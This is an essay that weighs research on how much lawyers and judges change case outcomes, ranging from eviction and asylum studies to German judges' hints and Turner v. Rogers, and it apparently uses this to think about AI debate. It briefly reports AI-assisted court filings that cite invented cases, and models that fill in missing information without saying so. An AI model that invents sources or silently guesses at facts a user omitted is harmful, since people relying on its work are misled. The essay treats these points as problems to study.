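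| Massachusetts unemployment appeals | They called for help | A list of other providers | Had the judge lead the questioning | No significant change in wins, and a delay of 16 days |

Small samples do not explain all of the difference between the experiments. A simple calculation from the raw eviction rates in the Housing Court gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and Greiner and colleagues' statistical models give a narrower range. Full representation could have prevented some evictions there without the experiment detecting it, but an effect as large as the 28 points in the District Court is very unlikely.

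The unemployment experiment measures the effect of being offered a lawyer much more precisely than the effect of having one. If workers won at rates close to the state's averages (47% when they appealed and 75% when the employer did), the margin of error for the effect of an offer is 12 to 14 points. But 39% of the workers without an offer found representation elsewhere, while 90% of those with an offer were represented. Estimating the effect of having representation means dividing by this 51-point difference, which roughly doubles the margin, to about 25 points. Having a lawyer could therefore have helped quite a lot. J-PAL reports that representation from other sources did not affect the chance of winning, but Greiner and Pattanayak reached no firm conclusion about this, which fits the numbers better.

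Help from other sources could also explain the Housing Court result, since about 56% of the people there who went to court without an offer of full representation used the lawyer for the day. Greiner and colleagues consider the possibility that a short session with a lawyer, on top of the clinic, worked as well as full representation. They were uneasy about this explanation after comparing the two Massachusetts courts. About two-thirds of the people in the Housing Court lost their homes whichever kind of help they were offered, much like the people without lawyers in the District Court. If the limited help had worked as well as full representation, one might expect them to have done about as well as the people with lawyers in the District Court.

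Greiner and colleagues warn that this comparison is risky because chance did not decide which court a case went to. The legal aid office in the Housing Court experiment objected that the District Court office had selected cases where a lawyer could change the outcome. J-PAL argues more generally that some people will win or lose whether or not they have a lawyer, so the effect of an offer depends on how an office finds the others. People who call for help and attend a meeting may also be better than most at managing on their own.

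Greiner and colleagues replied to the office that even a mixture of strong, weak and borderline cases should have produced some difference between the two groups, and that the results were nearly identical. This reply is weaker than it looks, because with a margin of 14 points, two groups can end up one point apart by chance even if a lawyer helped one client in ten. It's also hard to know how many people who lost their homes in the Housing Court had a defence that a lawyer could have used.

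Another possibility is that the court did what a lawyer would have done. In the unemployment appeals, an agency employee had already gathered documents, and the judge asked the first questions. This active judging could well have brought out facts that the worker failed to mention. But a helpful judge doesn't always make a lawyer unnecessary. The Manhattan experiment used three judges chosen by the court's administrators for their fairness and willingness to help people without lawyers, and the offers of a lawyer still made a 20-point difference. None of the four experiments varied how active the judge was, so field studies of active judging are a better test.

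A judge who takes over a case may also keep a good lawyer from helping. Greiner and colleagues cite a 1972 study in which W. Vaughan Stapleton and Lee Teitelbaum randomly offered lawyers to young people accused of delinquency in two courts, which they called Zenith and Gotham. In Zenith, the offers reduced the share found delinquent from 56% to 40%. In Gotham, they had no discernible effect. The judges there dominated informal hearings and discouraged lawyers from asserting their clients' rights, such as the right to stay silent. The Housing Specialists may have had a similar effect by pushing so many people into settlements, in which case the lack of a difference between the two groups would be a bad sign about the court.

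The lawyers' style may also have mattered. In slides about the two Massachusetts eviction experiments, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy call the District Court lawyers "aggressive, confrontational, scary" and the Housing Court lawyers "facilitative, deal-brokering". In the District Court, people offered a lawyer demanded a jury in 81% of cases and filed an average of 1.4 motions before judgment, compared with 18% and 0.18 in the Housing Court.

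Demanding a jury trial did little by itself, since 74% of the people in the District Court who weren't offered a lawyer also demanded one. Greiner and colleagues suggest that the threat of a jury trial is more credible from a lawyer, who could conduct one. This explanation is plausible, but a different office worked in each court, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the lawyers' style from that of the court or the cases. If aggressive lawyering did win the extra cases, some landlords may have given in because a jury trial would be slow and troublesome, even though they had the better claim.

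The help claimants could get without an offer of a lawyer and the judge's questioning seem enough to explain the unemployment result, especially given the wide margin of error. The Housing Court result is harder to explain. People may have needed lawyers less in that court, the court may have given lawyers too little opportunity to help, or the cases may have been ones that few lawyers could have won.

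### What laypeople and lawyers put on paper

These experiments show little about what people without lawyers do wrong. Toy-Cronin and colleagues studied one part of this in *Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022) by having laypeople and lawyers explain the same legal problem through a mock online court. Retired judges then rated some of the claims without knowing who had written them. Because everyone started from the same problem, lawyers could not do better by picking stronger cases.

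Laypeople wrote worse claims overall. They were less likely to report legally important details, and when they did, they sometimes gave them no clear purpose or explained them confusingly. They also had trouble with corporate responsibility, which can affect whom a person should sue. But some laypeople wrote very good claims. Some lawyers wrote poor ones, and a few made the dispute so complicated that it would have cost too much to pursue.

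Judges in real courts see similar problems. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite a 2011 survey in which chief judges and clerks of federal trial courts complained that many filings by people without lawyers were hard to read, left out material information or buried important facts in a long story. A patient judge can find a buried fact without going beyond the record, but can't do that with a fact that was left out. If the café owner had put the joiner's email on page nine of a letter about the shelf, the judge could have found it there.

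The retired judges rated only the quality of the written claims and did not hold trials. The experiment therefore shows a skill gap between typical laypeople and lawyers, but not how many cases would end differently because of it. A good question at a hearing might fix some poor claims, and cross-examination could expose problems in a claim that looks fine on paper.

### New York's later offer of lawyers to poor tenants

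Seron and colleagues wondered whether their results would hold if every eligible tenant had a lawyer. New York City later introduced free representation in housing court for tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line, which let researchers test this. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* uses the programme's gradual rollout and court data from 2016 to 2019. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to have a judgment for possession of their home entered against them, owed less money under judgments and faced fewer eviction warrants.

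The journal version of *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes* adds that these tenants were less likely to be evicted, and that lawyers helped most when a tenant was at higher risk of losing the home. This suggests that an office that mainly reaches capable people with low-risk cases will have less effect. Eligibility in this study depended on income, whereas the Manhattan project in the 1990s and the District Court project took only people their lawyers expected to be able to help. The benefits therefore don't seem to depend on lawyers picking promising cases.

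A gradual rollout provides weaker evidence than a lottery because officials choose where to begin and other things can change in the meantime. But it can show the effects of an actual citywide policy, including any responses by landlords and judges, which a trial with a few hundred tenants cannot do. Together with the 1990s experiment, it provides strong evidence that lawyers change eviction results in New York, though not necessarily in a court run like the Massachusetts Housing Court.

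### People who use AI to represent themselves

People without lawyers can now ask an AI system to write their court papers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of plaintiffs who sued without a lawyer averaged 11.3% before the release and 16.9% after it. The share had been nearly flat before the release, then rose by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. The timing fits the spread of AI, but it can't show that AI caused the rise.

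Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from two large categories of cases. The test combines three features of the text: sentences of similar length, words that AI systems overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score high, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share that did. This left an increase of 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely instead of filling in a court's form.

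The flagged complaints look more professional in at least one respect, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in other freely written complaints from the same period. But *The New Pro Se* finds that, among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Cases with flagged complaints were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered. When a court entered a judgment for one side, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4% of the time and the others 8.4%, but there were too few judgments to tell whether AI affected the chance of winning.

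The study doesn't establish that AI makes people lose, because the people who seem to have used AI may differ in other ways from those who seem not to have. Comparisons of tenants with and without lawyers have the same problem. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the others. Some of these people might never have sued if they had needed to write the complaint themselves. If their claims were weaker on average, the flagged complaints could fail more often even if AI improved every one of them. Many recent cases were also still pending, and their outcomes could change the results.

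The extra citations are not much evidence of better advocacy either. Lou and Shin note that courts have received AI-assisted filings with invented cases, and people without legal training are poorly equipped to catch such errors. They may also tend to trust AI advice. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) reports that laypeople who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on an AI system's advice than on a lawyer's. In a separate experiment, participants could tell the two apart better than chance.

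Lou and Shin argue that an AI system can reason well about law and still be a poor substitute for a lawyer. Legal tests usually give the system a question that an expert has prepared, with the important facts in order and the irrelevant ones removed. Lou and Shin added typing errors and irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions, and the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. These results are weak evidence about the much stronger systems available by late 2026. The questions also kept all the relevant facts, so the experiment did not test what happens when a user omits one.

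That omission is the more serious problem for someone like the café owner. If she asks for help with a dispute about a crooked shelf and never mentions the email, an AI system may write her an excellent argument about the shelf. A good lawyer would ask what she and the joiner had said to each other about payment, and an AI system could too. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study in which models given incomplete instructions filled in the missing information without saying so and answered 41.1% of the time. Newer systems may ask more often, but a test that supplies all the facts would not measure whether they do.

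## Philadelphia murder trials with stronger and weaker defence lawyers

The eviction and unemployment experiments mostly compared people who had a lawyer with people who had none or only brief help. A weak debater is more like a lawyer who argues the case, but less well than another lawyer would. Philadelphia's courts unintentionally created a good test of what difference a better lawyer makes. Since 1993, a clerk's log book has determined which of two kinds of lawyer defends a poor person charged with murder.

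### Every fifth defendant

About 95% of murder defendants in Philadelphia cannot afford a lawyer, so the county pays for one. The Defender Association, a nonprofit that employs the city's public defenders, had long represented nearly all poor defendants except those charged with murder, for whom judges appointed private lawyers. In April 1993 the Association began to take some murder cases. At a short hearing soon after arrest, a clerk entered each murder defendant in a log book and assigned every fifth one to the public defenders. Judges chose private lawyers for the rest.

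*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) covers 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The clerk had assigned 480 of them to public defenders. These defendants were similar to the rest in age, race, neighbourhood and criminal record, and chance could easily explain the differences.

Many defendants later changed lawyers. Some found the money to hire their own, and public defenders had to give up a case if, for example, their office had once represented an important witness. By the formal arraignment, a later hearing on the charges, only 59% of the defendants assigned to public defenders still had one, and 15.5% of the defendants assigned to other lawyers had been moved to one. Anderson and Heaton therefore divided the difference in results by the difference in representation, here 44 points, as in the eviction experiments. They also adjusted for the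 defendants' charges, records and other characteristics.

| Outcome | Assigned an appointed lawyer | Assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | No clear change |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | 2.6 years lower |
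| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | 21 points higher |

In relative terms, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The evidence is weakest for murder convictions. Without the adjustments, the effect is 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the adjusted figure is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

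The result for life sentences is much more reliable. It is about the same with and without the adjustments, and it also appears among people charged together in the same case, where the police work and witnesses were the same. In this smaller group, public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 21 percentage points, but their effects on murder convictions and time in prison were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Death sentences were too rare to study in either group.

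Anderson and Heaton also compared defendants according to the lawyer they ended up with, as most earlier studies had done. In that comparison, public defenders appeared to have no effect on murder convictions and to reduce life sentences by only 5 points, because selection hid most of the difference between the two kinds of lawyer.

### Guilty pleas and what they say about advocacy

Public defenders appear to have done much of their work outside the courtroom. Their clients were just as likely as those of appointed lawyers to be convicted of something, and much more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton interpret this to mean that public defenders persuaded more clients to accept a lesser charge and so avoid a life sentence. Clients of appointed lawyers went to trial more often, but this won them few extra acquittals.

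Public defenders must also have lost a smaller share of the cases they took to trial, since more of their clients pleaded guilty but about the same share were convicted overall, whether by plea or at trial. They may have argued better or been better at choosing which cases to try. The data can't separate these explanations.

Part of the effect in Philadelphia came from good advice to clients, which has no obvious counterpart in AI debate, where the judge always hears both sides and nobody negotiates. This limits how far the study applies to AI debate. Like the eviction experiments, the study doesn't show which outcomes were correct.

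### Pay, isolation and preparation

To find out why the results differed, Anderson and Heaton interviewed three judges, four current or recent public defenders and thirteen lawyers who had taken appointments. Anderson had worked for the Defender Association until 2004, which should matter little for the court data but is a reason for some caution about the interviews.

Appointed lawyers received $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. A lawyer could therefore earn as much from five full days of trial as from all the preparation, and earned nothing for preparing more. Federal capital trials, in which the defendant faces a possible death sentence, took an average of 1,889 hours of lawyers' time. Two appointed lawyers in Philadelphia who worked similar hours would have earned just over $2 an hour. Many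 of the lawyers willing to take these cases took more than they could prepare.

The way judges chose lawyers may have made this worse. Judges with crowded schedules had a reason to prefer lawyers who filed few motions and called few witnesses, which gave lawyers who wanted more appointments a reason to work that way. Appointed lawyers also needed a judge's permission to pay for an expert or investigator. At least one appointed lawyer denied that any of this affected his work.

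Public defenders were salaried and worked on each murder case in pairs, with investigators and specialists who looked into the client's background. They could hire experts without asking a judge. Most appointed lawyers worked alone. One described a "defense lawyer syndrome" in which a lawyer comes to believe the defence is much stronger than it is, a mistake a colleague might have noticed. Public defenders also met clients repeatedly, which helped them gain enough trust to recommend a plea, while one appointed lawyer thought time with the client was "highly overrated".

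These accounts fit the figures on guilty pleas, but they don't show how much each cause contributed. Some interviewees thought the appointed lawyers were at least as good in the courtroom as the public defenders, so the difference probably came more from preparation than from courtroom skill. The closest comparison in AI debate would be a debater that argues fluently but has barely read the source text.

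Anderson and Heaton suggest making trials depend less on the individual lawyer, through checklists, larger teams and more disclosure of evidence before trial. In most American criminal courts, defence lawyers often see the prosecution's witnesses for the first time at trial and have to improvise their cross-examination. Earlier disclosure would help a slow or inexperienced lawyer more than a brilliant one.

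### Good lawyers, bad lawyers and no lawyer in asylum cases

Philadelphia's defendants all had lawyers, so we can't tell from the study whether a bad lawyer is better than none. *Leveling the Odds* (Miller, Keith and Holmes, 2015) examines this question in American asylum cases, where an immigration judge decides whether a person has a well-founded fear of persecution at home. Documents and witnesses are often out of reach in another country, so the decision depends heavily on whether the judge believes the applicant. An experienced government lawyer argues against the claim.

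The study covers 197,704 decisions from 1990 to 2010 in which the applicant had one of 1,234 sampled lawyers or firms. Miller and colleagues measured a lawyer's quality mainly by the lawyer's past win rate before the same judge, which was 4% for a poor lawyer, 24% for an average one and 60% for a good one. They then estimated how an otherwise similar applicant would do with each kind of lawyer and with no lawyer.

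Applicants with an average lawyer were about 9 percentage points more likely to win than those without a lawyer, and those with a good lawyer about 40 points more likely. Applicants with poor lawyers did worse than those with none. Lawyers with the heaviest caseloads won 17 points less often than those with the lightest, which fits the complaints in Philadelphia about lawyers who took too many cases. Specializing in immigration law made no clear difference.

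A bad lawyer can harm a client. In 2011 a lawyer in Washington, D.C. was disbarred for misconduct that included missing filing deadlines for asylum applications and giving clients fake government receipts to hide the missed deadlines. An applicant without a lawyer might have filed on time.

But the study is only weak evidence of causation, because the lawyers were not assigned at random. A lawyer who accepts only strong cases will have a good record and keep winning, even without improving any applicant's chances. Miller and colleagues controlled for conditions in the applicant's country and whether the applicant had been in detention, among other things, but had no information on what had happened to each applicant.

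Miller and colleagues tested for selection and concluded that it was not a concern. But their test covered only whether an applicant had a lawyer, not whether stronger applicants found better lawyers. It also relied on Mexican nationality, which is supposed to affect the chance of having a lawyer without directly affecting the chance of winning. They chose this variable because Mexicans have an especially hard time claiming asylum, which suggests that it affects both.

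Another problem with the measure of quality is that a lawyer may have won 4% of cases before a judge because that judge rejects almost everyone. The study controls for judges' career backgrounds but not for how often each judge grants asylum, so some of the apparent effect of lawyers is probably an effect of judges. This could also make poor lawyers look worse than no lawyer, especially as the estimate for applicants without lawyers comes from a separate model. *Leveling the Odds* is good evidence that having a lawyer is different from having a competent one. Its finding that a poor lawyer is worse than none is plausible but unproven.

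### The test in Strickland v. Washington

A convicted person in the United States can ask a court to overturn the verdict because of a bad defence lawyer. The test comes from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), and it is the one that Jeremiah Sweeney was trying to meet in *Clark v. Sweeney*. The U.S. Supreme Court required two things:

- The lawyer's performance was deficient, meaning that it fell below an objective standard of reasonableness.
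- There is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors.

A reasonable probability is one "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". It can be less than 50%, so the defendant does not have to show that the errors probably changed the result. Courts presume harm in a few situations, such as when a defendant had no lawyer.

Washington committed three murders in Florida in 1976 and pleaded guilty against his lawyer's advice. The trial judge had told him that he respected people who admit responsibility, and the lawyer relied on that remark in arguing against a death sentence. The lawyer talked to Washington about his background and telephoned his wife and mother, but did not look for other character witnesses or ask for a psychiatric examination. The judge sentenced Washington to death. Washington later produced statements from fourteen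 friends, neighbours and relatives who would have testified for him, and two reports on his mental state.

The justices thought the lawyer had made a reasonable choice. Calling more witnesses could have let the prosecution bring in Washington's criminal history, which the lawyer had kept out. According to the reports, Washington had been depressed about money but not extremely disturbed, which contradicted what the lawyer had argued. Given how terrible the crimes were, the justices saw no reasonable probability that the new evidence would have saved him.

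The test is hard to meet. Courts must presume that a lawyer acted competently, and a strategic choice made after a thorough investigation is "virtually unchallengeable". A court can also reject a claim because the errors would not have changed the result, without deciding whether the lawyer performed badly. The defendant must also point to specific errors, but much of what went wrong in Philadelphia was a general lack of time and effort.

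Courts found appointed lawyers ineffective in at least forty Philadelphia capital cases over sixteen years. In one case, the lawyer had never met his client before the trial and remembered only one telephone call, which lasted less than half an hour. Anderson and Heaton estimate that if public defenders had represented the 2,459 people in their study who had other lawyers, 396 fewer would have received life sentences. The forty rulings and the 396 life sentences cover different cases and periods, so comparing them doesn't show how often courts detect ineffective lawyers. The estimate is also an average, so it can't identify which people a better lawyer would have helped, and *Strickland* requires proof about each individual defendant.

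### Judging a lawyer by the record the lawyer made

A court reviewing a trial mostly sees what the lawyers put into the record. In his *Strickland* dissent, which Anderson and Heaton quote, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that evidence of the harm a bad lawyer did to a defendant may be "missing from the record precisely because of the incompetence of defense counsel".

Some gaps can be filled later. Washington found people who said what they would have told the judge, and if the café owner had been on trial for a crime, a new lawyer could have produced the forgotten email. But someone has to know there is something to look for and find it years later. The original lawyer's silence is little help, because there may have been nothing to find or nobody may have looked.

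Other gaps can't be filled. If a lawyer failed to cross-examine a witness properly, nobody knows what the witness would have said. Marshall thought it might be impossible to tell from a transcript how the prosecution's case would have stood up to a shrewd and well-prepared opponent. The test makes this worse, because evidence that a weak lawyer never challenged tends to look stronger than it is, and a court is less likely to find that errors mattered when the evidence of guilt looks overwhelming.

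Plea negotiations leave even less of a record. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), a lawyer never told his client about an offer of ninety days in jail, and the client later received three years. The Supreme Court confirmed that the right to a competent lawyer covers such mistakes, but in that case the prosecutor had made the offer in a letter. It is much harder to prove that a client would have accepted a plea if the lawyer had visited more often, although visiting too rarely seems to have been a common failure in Philadelphia.

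Someone reviewing the transcript of an AI debate would have the same trouble if the honest debater had missed its best argument. But they could rerun the debate with a stronger model on that side and see whether the verdict changed. A court has to decide whether to order a new trial without knowing how it would turn out.

### Why courts defer to defence lawyers

The U.S. Supreme Court had serious reasons for making the test hard to meet. Almost any decision looks like a mistake once the client has lost, and two excellent lawyers might defend the same client differently. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote the majority opinion, worried that close scrutiny would lead to a second trial after every conviction, this time about the defence lawyer's work. Lawyers might then refuse appointments, trust their clients less and argue less boldly. Detailed rules could also distract them from defending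 their clients.

Washington's own case supports Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's argument. His lawyer had a sensible reason for leaving out the witnesses, even though their absence looked like an obvious omission. Justice William Brennan opposed the death penalty and would have vacated Washington's sentence for that reason, but he joined her opinion because he thought the test was flexible enough for courts to recognize serious failures by lawyers.

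In Philadelphia, judges chose the appointed lawyers, and the county paid them by a schedule that rewarded trials over preparation. The government could change both practices without deciding whether any particular lawyer had failed. O'Connor's argument that the government is not responsible for lawyers' errors, and so cannot prevent them, applies poorly there.

In 2011 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court asked a lower court to consider whether the fees in capital cases were so low that courts could presume the lawyers ineffective. The judge who investigated concluded in February 2012 that the system "punishes counsel for handling these cases correctly". That month, the Philadelphia court raised the fee for the lead lawyer in a capital case to a flat $10,000, whether or not the case went to trial. It did not change the fees for other murder cases.

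## Judges required to help a weaker party in Europe and the United States

Better pay for defence lawyers would protect some people from weak advocacy. Another approach is to make judges do part of an advocate's work. Some judges have a legal duty to do this, although the U.S. Supreme Court told appeals judges in *Clark v. Sweeney* to leave the choice of claims to the parties. German civil judges must point out gaps in a party's case, courts in the European Union must check consumer contracts for unfair terms, and American judges who decide disability claims must investigate those claims themselves. In most American trial courts, judges can choose whether to help people without lawyers, and researchers who watched hearings in three places saw them give little help.

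### The German judge's duty to point out gaps

In a German civil case, the parties decide what to claim and which facts to assert, much as they do in an American one, but the judge must help them do it properly. Section 139 of the German Code of Civil Procedure requires the judge to discuss the facts and the law with the parties as far as necessary, and to ask questions. The judge must also try to get each party to state all the significant facts in time, complete any partial explanations, name its evidence and make the right requests to the court. Parties with lawyers are entitled to this help too.

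Under the same section, a judge may not base a ruling on an important point that a party has overlooked, or that the judge sees differently from both sides, without first raising it and allowing a response. A German civil judge who ruled as the Fourth Circuit did in *Clark*, on a theory that Maryland had no chance to answer, would break this rule. The judge must give these prompts, which German lawyers call hints, as early as possible and note them in the file.

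Suppose the café owner is in a German court and talks only about the crooked shelf. Her defence is incomplete, since a crooked shelf doesn't show how much less she owes. The judge should tell her this and ask whether she complained to the joiner, what she wanted him to do and what he answered. If she replies that he was fine with the five thousand, the judge should explain that this could settle the case, then ask when he said so and how she can prove it. She may well remember the email then. The joiner can then respond, and might say that his offer depended on her paying within a week.

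The judge may not supply a defence unrelated to anything the defendant has said. Suppose the joiner had sued after the time limit for his claim had passed. A German debtor can then refuse to pay, but the court ignores the time limit unless the debtor invokes it. In 2003 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that if a judge suggests this defence to the debtor, the other side can have the judge removed for apparent bias.

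The boundary is less clear if the owner has said nothing about her dealings with the joiner after the job. Asking both of them what they agreed about payment is neutral, because the answer could hurt either one. But asking her "didn't he let you off the rest?" suggests the answer, and the joiner could reasonably feel that the judge had become her lawyer.

If the judge fails to ask, the owner can appeal. Under section 529, a German appeals court normally accepts the facts that the first court found, and section 531 excludes most new arguments and evidence. One exception allows a defence that a party did not raise because of a procedural defect, such as the judge's failure to give a required hint. The owner has to complain about the missing hint in her appeal and explain what she would have said if the judge had asked. The appeals court can then consider the email. Only the file can prove that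 the judge gave a hint, so she doesn't need to rely on anyone's memory of the hearing.

But this exception helps her only if the judge had a duty to ask. If nothing she said called for a question about the joiner's answer, she lost because she forgot the email, and section 531 excludes evidence that a party left out through negligence. The German rule therefore helps people who present their case badly more than it helps people who hardly present it.

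### Langbein and his critics

The legal historian John Langbein is the best-known American admirer of this system. In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), he argued that American judges should take the lead in gathering facts, while lawyers would still argue the law, propose witnesses and criticize the judge's work. German courts also don't divide a case into a long pretrial phase and a single trial, as American courts do. Langbein thought this gave lawyers little reason for stage fright, because the judge holds as many hearings as the case needs and a lawyer who lacks a document at one hearing can bring it to the next.

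Langbein thought American procedure depends on lawyers being evenly matched but does little to make them so. He accepted that a bad lawyer can harm a client in Germany too, but thought the judge's work limits the harm. For example, a German court chooses the expert and decides which facts the expert should assume, so a party who can't afford an impressive expert is at less of a disadvantage.

Langbein was unimpressed by the main thing American lawyers would give up, their control of cross-examination. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore had called cross-examination the greatest engine ever invented for discovering the truth. Bryant, in *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*, quotes Langbein's reply that Wigmore's claim was "nothing more than an article of faith".

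Bryant questions both Langbein's comparative method and his idea of procedural justice. Ronald Allen and three co-authors had already replied to Langbein in 1988, calling in their subtitle for "more details and fewer generalities". Samuel Gross defended American procedure on different grounds, arguing that its inefficiency has some value, partly because the expense discourages people from suing. This would do little to help the café owner, who did not choose to be in court.

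The complaint about generalities is more serious. Langbein mainly compared how the two systems are designed, which can't show how often German judges give the hints they are required to give or how many verdicts those hints correct. Letting the judge lead the questioning also has a drawback. German lawyers tend to ask witnesses little after the judge has finished, because questioning a witness at length may seem to imply that the judge did a poor job. If the judge has misunderstood the case, German lawyers may therefore do less to correct the mistake than American lawyers would.

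### Unfair terms in consumer contracts

European Union law gives judges a narrower task. Under a 1993 directive, unfair terms in a contract between a business and a consumer do not bind the consumer. In *Océano Grupo Editorial* (2000), publishers sued five customers in Barcelona for unpaid instalments on encyclopaedias. The contracts required disputes to go to court in that city, where the publishers had their main offices but none of the customers lived. No customer had yet challenged this clause, and the Barcelona judge asked the European Court of Justice whether a court could raise the problem for them.

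The European judges answered that it could, and that a clause of this kind is unfair. They reasoned from the consumer's weaker position, which the court describes again in its fact sheet *Unfair Terms* (2023). Consumers have less bargaining power and less knowledge than sellers, so they agree to terms they cannot influence. They may also not know the law well enough to recognize an unfair term, and a lawyer may cost more than the sum at stake. The judges concluded that the directive would fail to protect such people if they had to invoke it themselves. *The Active Role of Courts in Consumer Litigation* points out that this treats the consumer as weak in court as well as in the original bargain.

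*Océano* confirmed that judges have this power, and *Pannon GSM Zrt. v Erzsébet Sustikné Győrfi* (2009) made using it a duty. A Hungarian phone company had gone to the court for its own headquarters to sue a customer who lived about 275 kilometres away on a disability allowance. The European judges held that a national court must examine whether such a term is unfair once it has the facts and law it needs. The consumer may keep the term after the court has told her about the problem. In *Banif Plus Bank* (2013), they added that a court that finds a term unfair should normally let both sides comment before it rules.

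In *Lintner* (2020), a Hungarian borrower challenged terms that let UniCredit Bank change her foreign-currency mortgage without her agreement. The European judges held that the Hungarian court's duty to examine other terms in the contract covered only those connected with the subject of her claim.

This task is easier for a judge than the one in section 139. The contract is usually already in the file, so the judge can read the suspicious clause without guessing what a party has forgotten. The judge also doesn't have to decide which side argued worse, because the law treats every consumer as the weaker party. This makes the rule predictable but crude. It covers a rich consumer with an excellent lawyer but not the café owner, because she ordered her counter for a business.

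### Judges who investigate disability claims

Some American judges have a broader duty. When the Social Security Administration refuses someone disability benefits, that person can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency. No lawyer represents the agency at the hearing. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), Justice Clarence Thomas called these hearings inquisitorial and wrote that the judge must "investigate the facts and develop the arguments both for and against granting benefits".

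Juatassa Sims applied for benefits because of joint disease, carpal tunnel syndrome and other ailments. After an administrative law judge rejected her claim, her lawyer wrote to the agency's Appeals Council, which declined to review the decision. Sims then complained in federal court that the judge should have ordered another medical examination and had left several of her ailments out of the questions to an expert on jobs. The Fifth Circuit refused to consider these complaints because her lawyer's letter had not mentioned them. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four.

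Only three other justices joined the part of Thomas's opinion about the judge's duty. Justice O'Connor provided the fifth vote, but she relied on the agency's instructions. The agency's standard form had three lines for people's reasons and included an estimate that the whole task would take ten minutes. The four dissenters also accepted that the judge investigates both sides, but they did not think this excused a person who had failed to raise an argument with the agency before taking it to court.

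The dissenters in *Sims* assumed that people would at least have to raise their arguments at the first hearing. SCOTUSblog reports that the Supreme Court later built on *Sims* in *Carr v. Saul*, ruling that people who had not done so could still object in court that the agency had appointed their judges unlawfully.

Courts can enforce the duty to investigate. In the Fifth Circuit's *Kane v. Heckler* (1984), a woman without a lawyer had lost her benefits after a five-minute hearing. The appeals judges found that the administrative law judge had not adequately developed the facts or questioned her about why she said she couldn't work. But a claimant who appeals on this ground also has to show that better questions could have brought out evidence that might have changed the result. She therefore has to work out afterward what the judge should have learned, as in a German appeal over a missing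 hint.

### Turner v. Rogers and four substitutes for a lawyer

Ordinary American trial judges have no general duty to investigate. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a trial court must do for a person who may go to jail without having had a lawyer. Michael Turner had to pay $51.73 a week in child support in South Carolina. Judges had held him in contempt five times for not paying, and by January 2008 he was $5,728.76 behind. Neither he nor the child's mother, Rebecca Rogers, had a lawyer at the next hearing.

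A court may not jail a parent for this kind of contempt if the parent cannot pay. The judge asked Turner if he wanted to say anything. Turner apologized and said that he had been using drugs, had broken his back and had applied for disability benefits. The judge sentenced him to twelve months without asking about his income. The order form had a line for recording whether he could pay, and the judge left it unmarked.

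Turner argued that the Constitution entitled him to a lawyer, and all nine justices disagreed. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for five of them, thought that a parent's ability to pay is often a fairly simple question. He also worried that giving a lawyer to Turner but not to Rogers could make the hearing less fair to her and the child. Yet the majority held that jailing Turner had violated his rights, because he had neither a lawyer nor an adequate substitute. Four measures together would have been enough:

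- notice that his ability to pay was the critical issue
- a form asking about his finances
- a chance at the hearing to respond to statements and questions about them
- an express finding by the judge that he was able to pay

With notice, Turner would have known to talk about money instead of apologizing. The form would have put the main facts in front of the judge, and his broken back would have been an obvious thing to ask about. The express finding makes it harder for a judge to skip the question of whether a man can pay, because the judge must state in writing that he can.

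This approach works because the critical question is the same in every such case, so a court can prepare for it. Breyer left open what would be necessary in an unusually complex case, or when the parent owes the money to the government, which is likely to have a lawyer.

In dissent, Thomas objected that neither side had asked for these measures. The federal government had proposed them as a friend of the court, and Turner's own lawyers had argued that nothing less than a lawyer would be enough. Since the lower courts had never considered the question, nobody had explored what other states do. The majority therefore helped Turner in much the way that the Supreme Court later criticized in *Clark*. Justice Ginsburg, who had written the *Greenlaw* opinion on party presentation, joined the majority.

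Thomas also pointed out that Turner had several times paid soon after a judge held him in contempt. Better questions might have shown that he could pay this time too, but the judge did not ask them and sentenced Turner to twelve months without knowing whether he could pay.

### What researchers saw in American courtrooms

Since the late 1990s, scholars and court officials have urged ordinary trial judges to explain the law to people without lawyers and ask about missing facts. *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (Carpenter, Shanahan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the judicial ethics rules of the US states and the District of Columbia. The rules permitted such help in 29 jurisdictions, encouraged it in 11 and did not mention it in 11.

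To find out what judges do in practice, Carpenter and colleagues spent about 200 hours in courts in three places and took verbatim notes on 357 hearings before eleven judges. All the hearings were on requests for protective orders against abuse or stalking. The law on these orders is similar across the country, and most of the parties have no lawyer. The researchers gave the places invented names. "Centerville" trained its judges to help people without lawyers, and its appeals courts sometimes required them to ask questions to bring out all the important facts. "Plainville" gave its judges no such training or guidance, so the researchers expected them to help much less.

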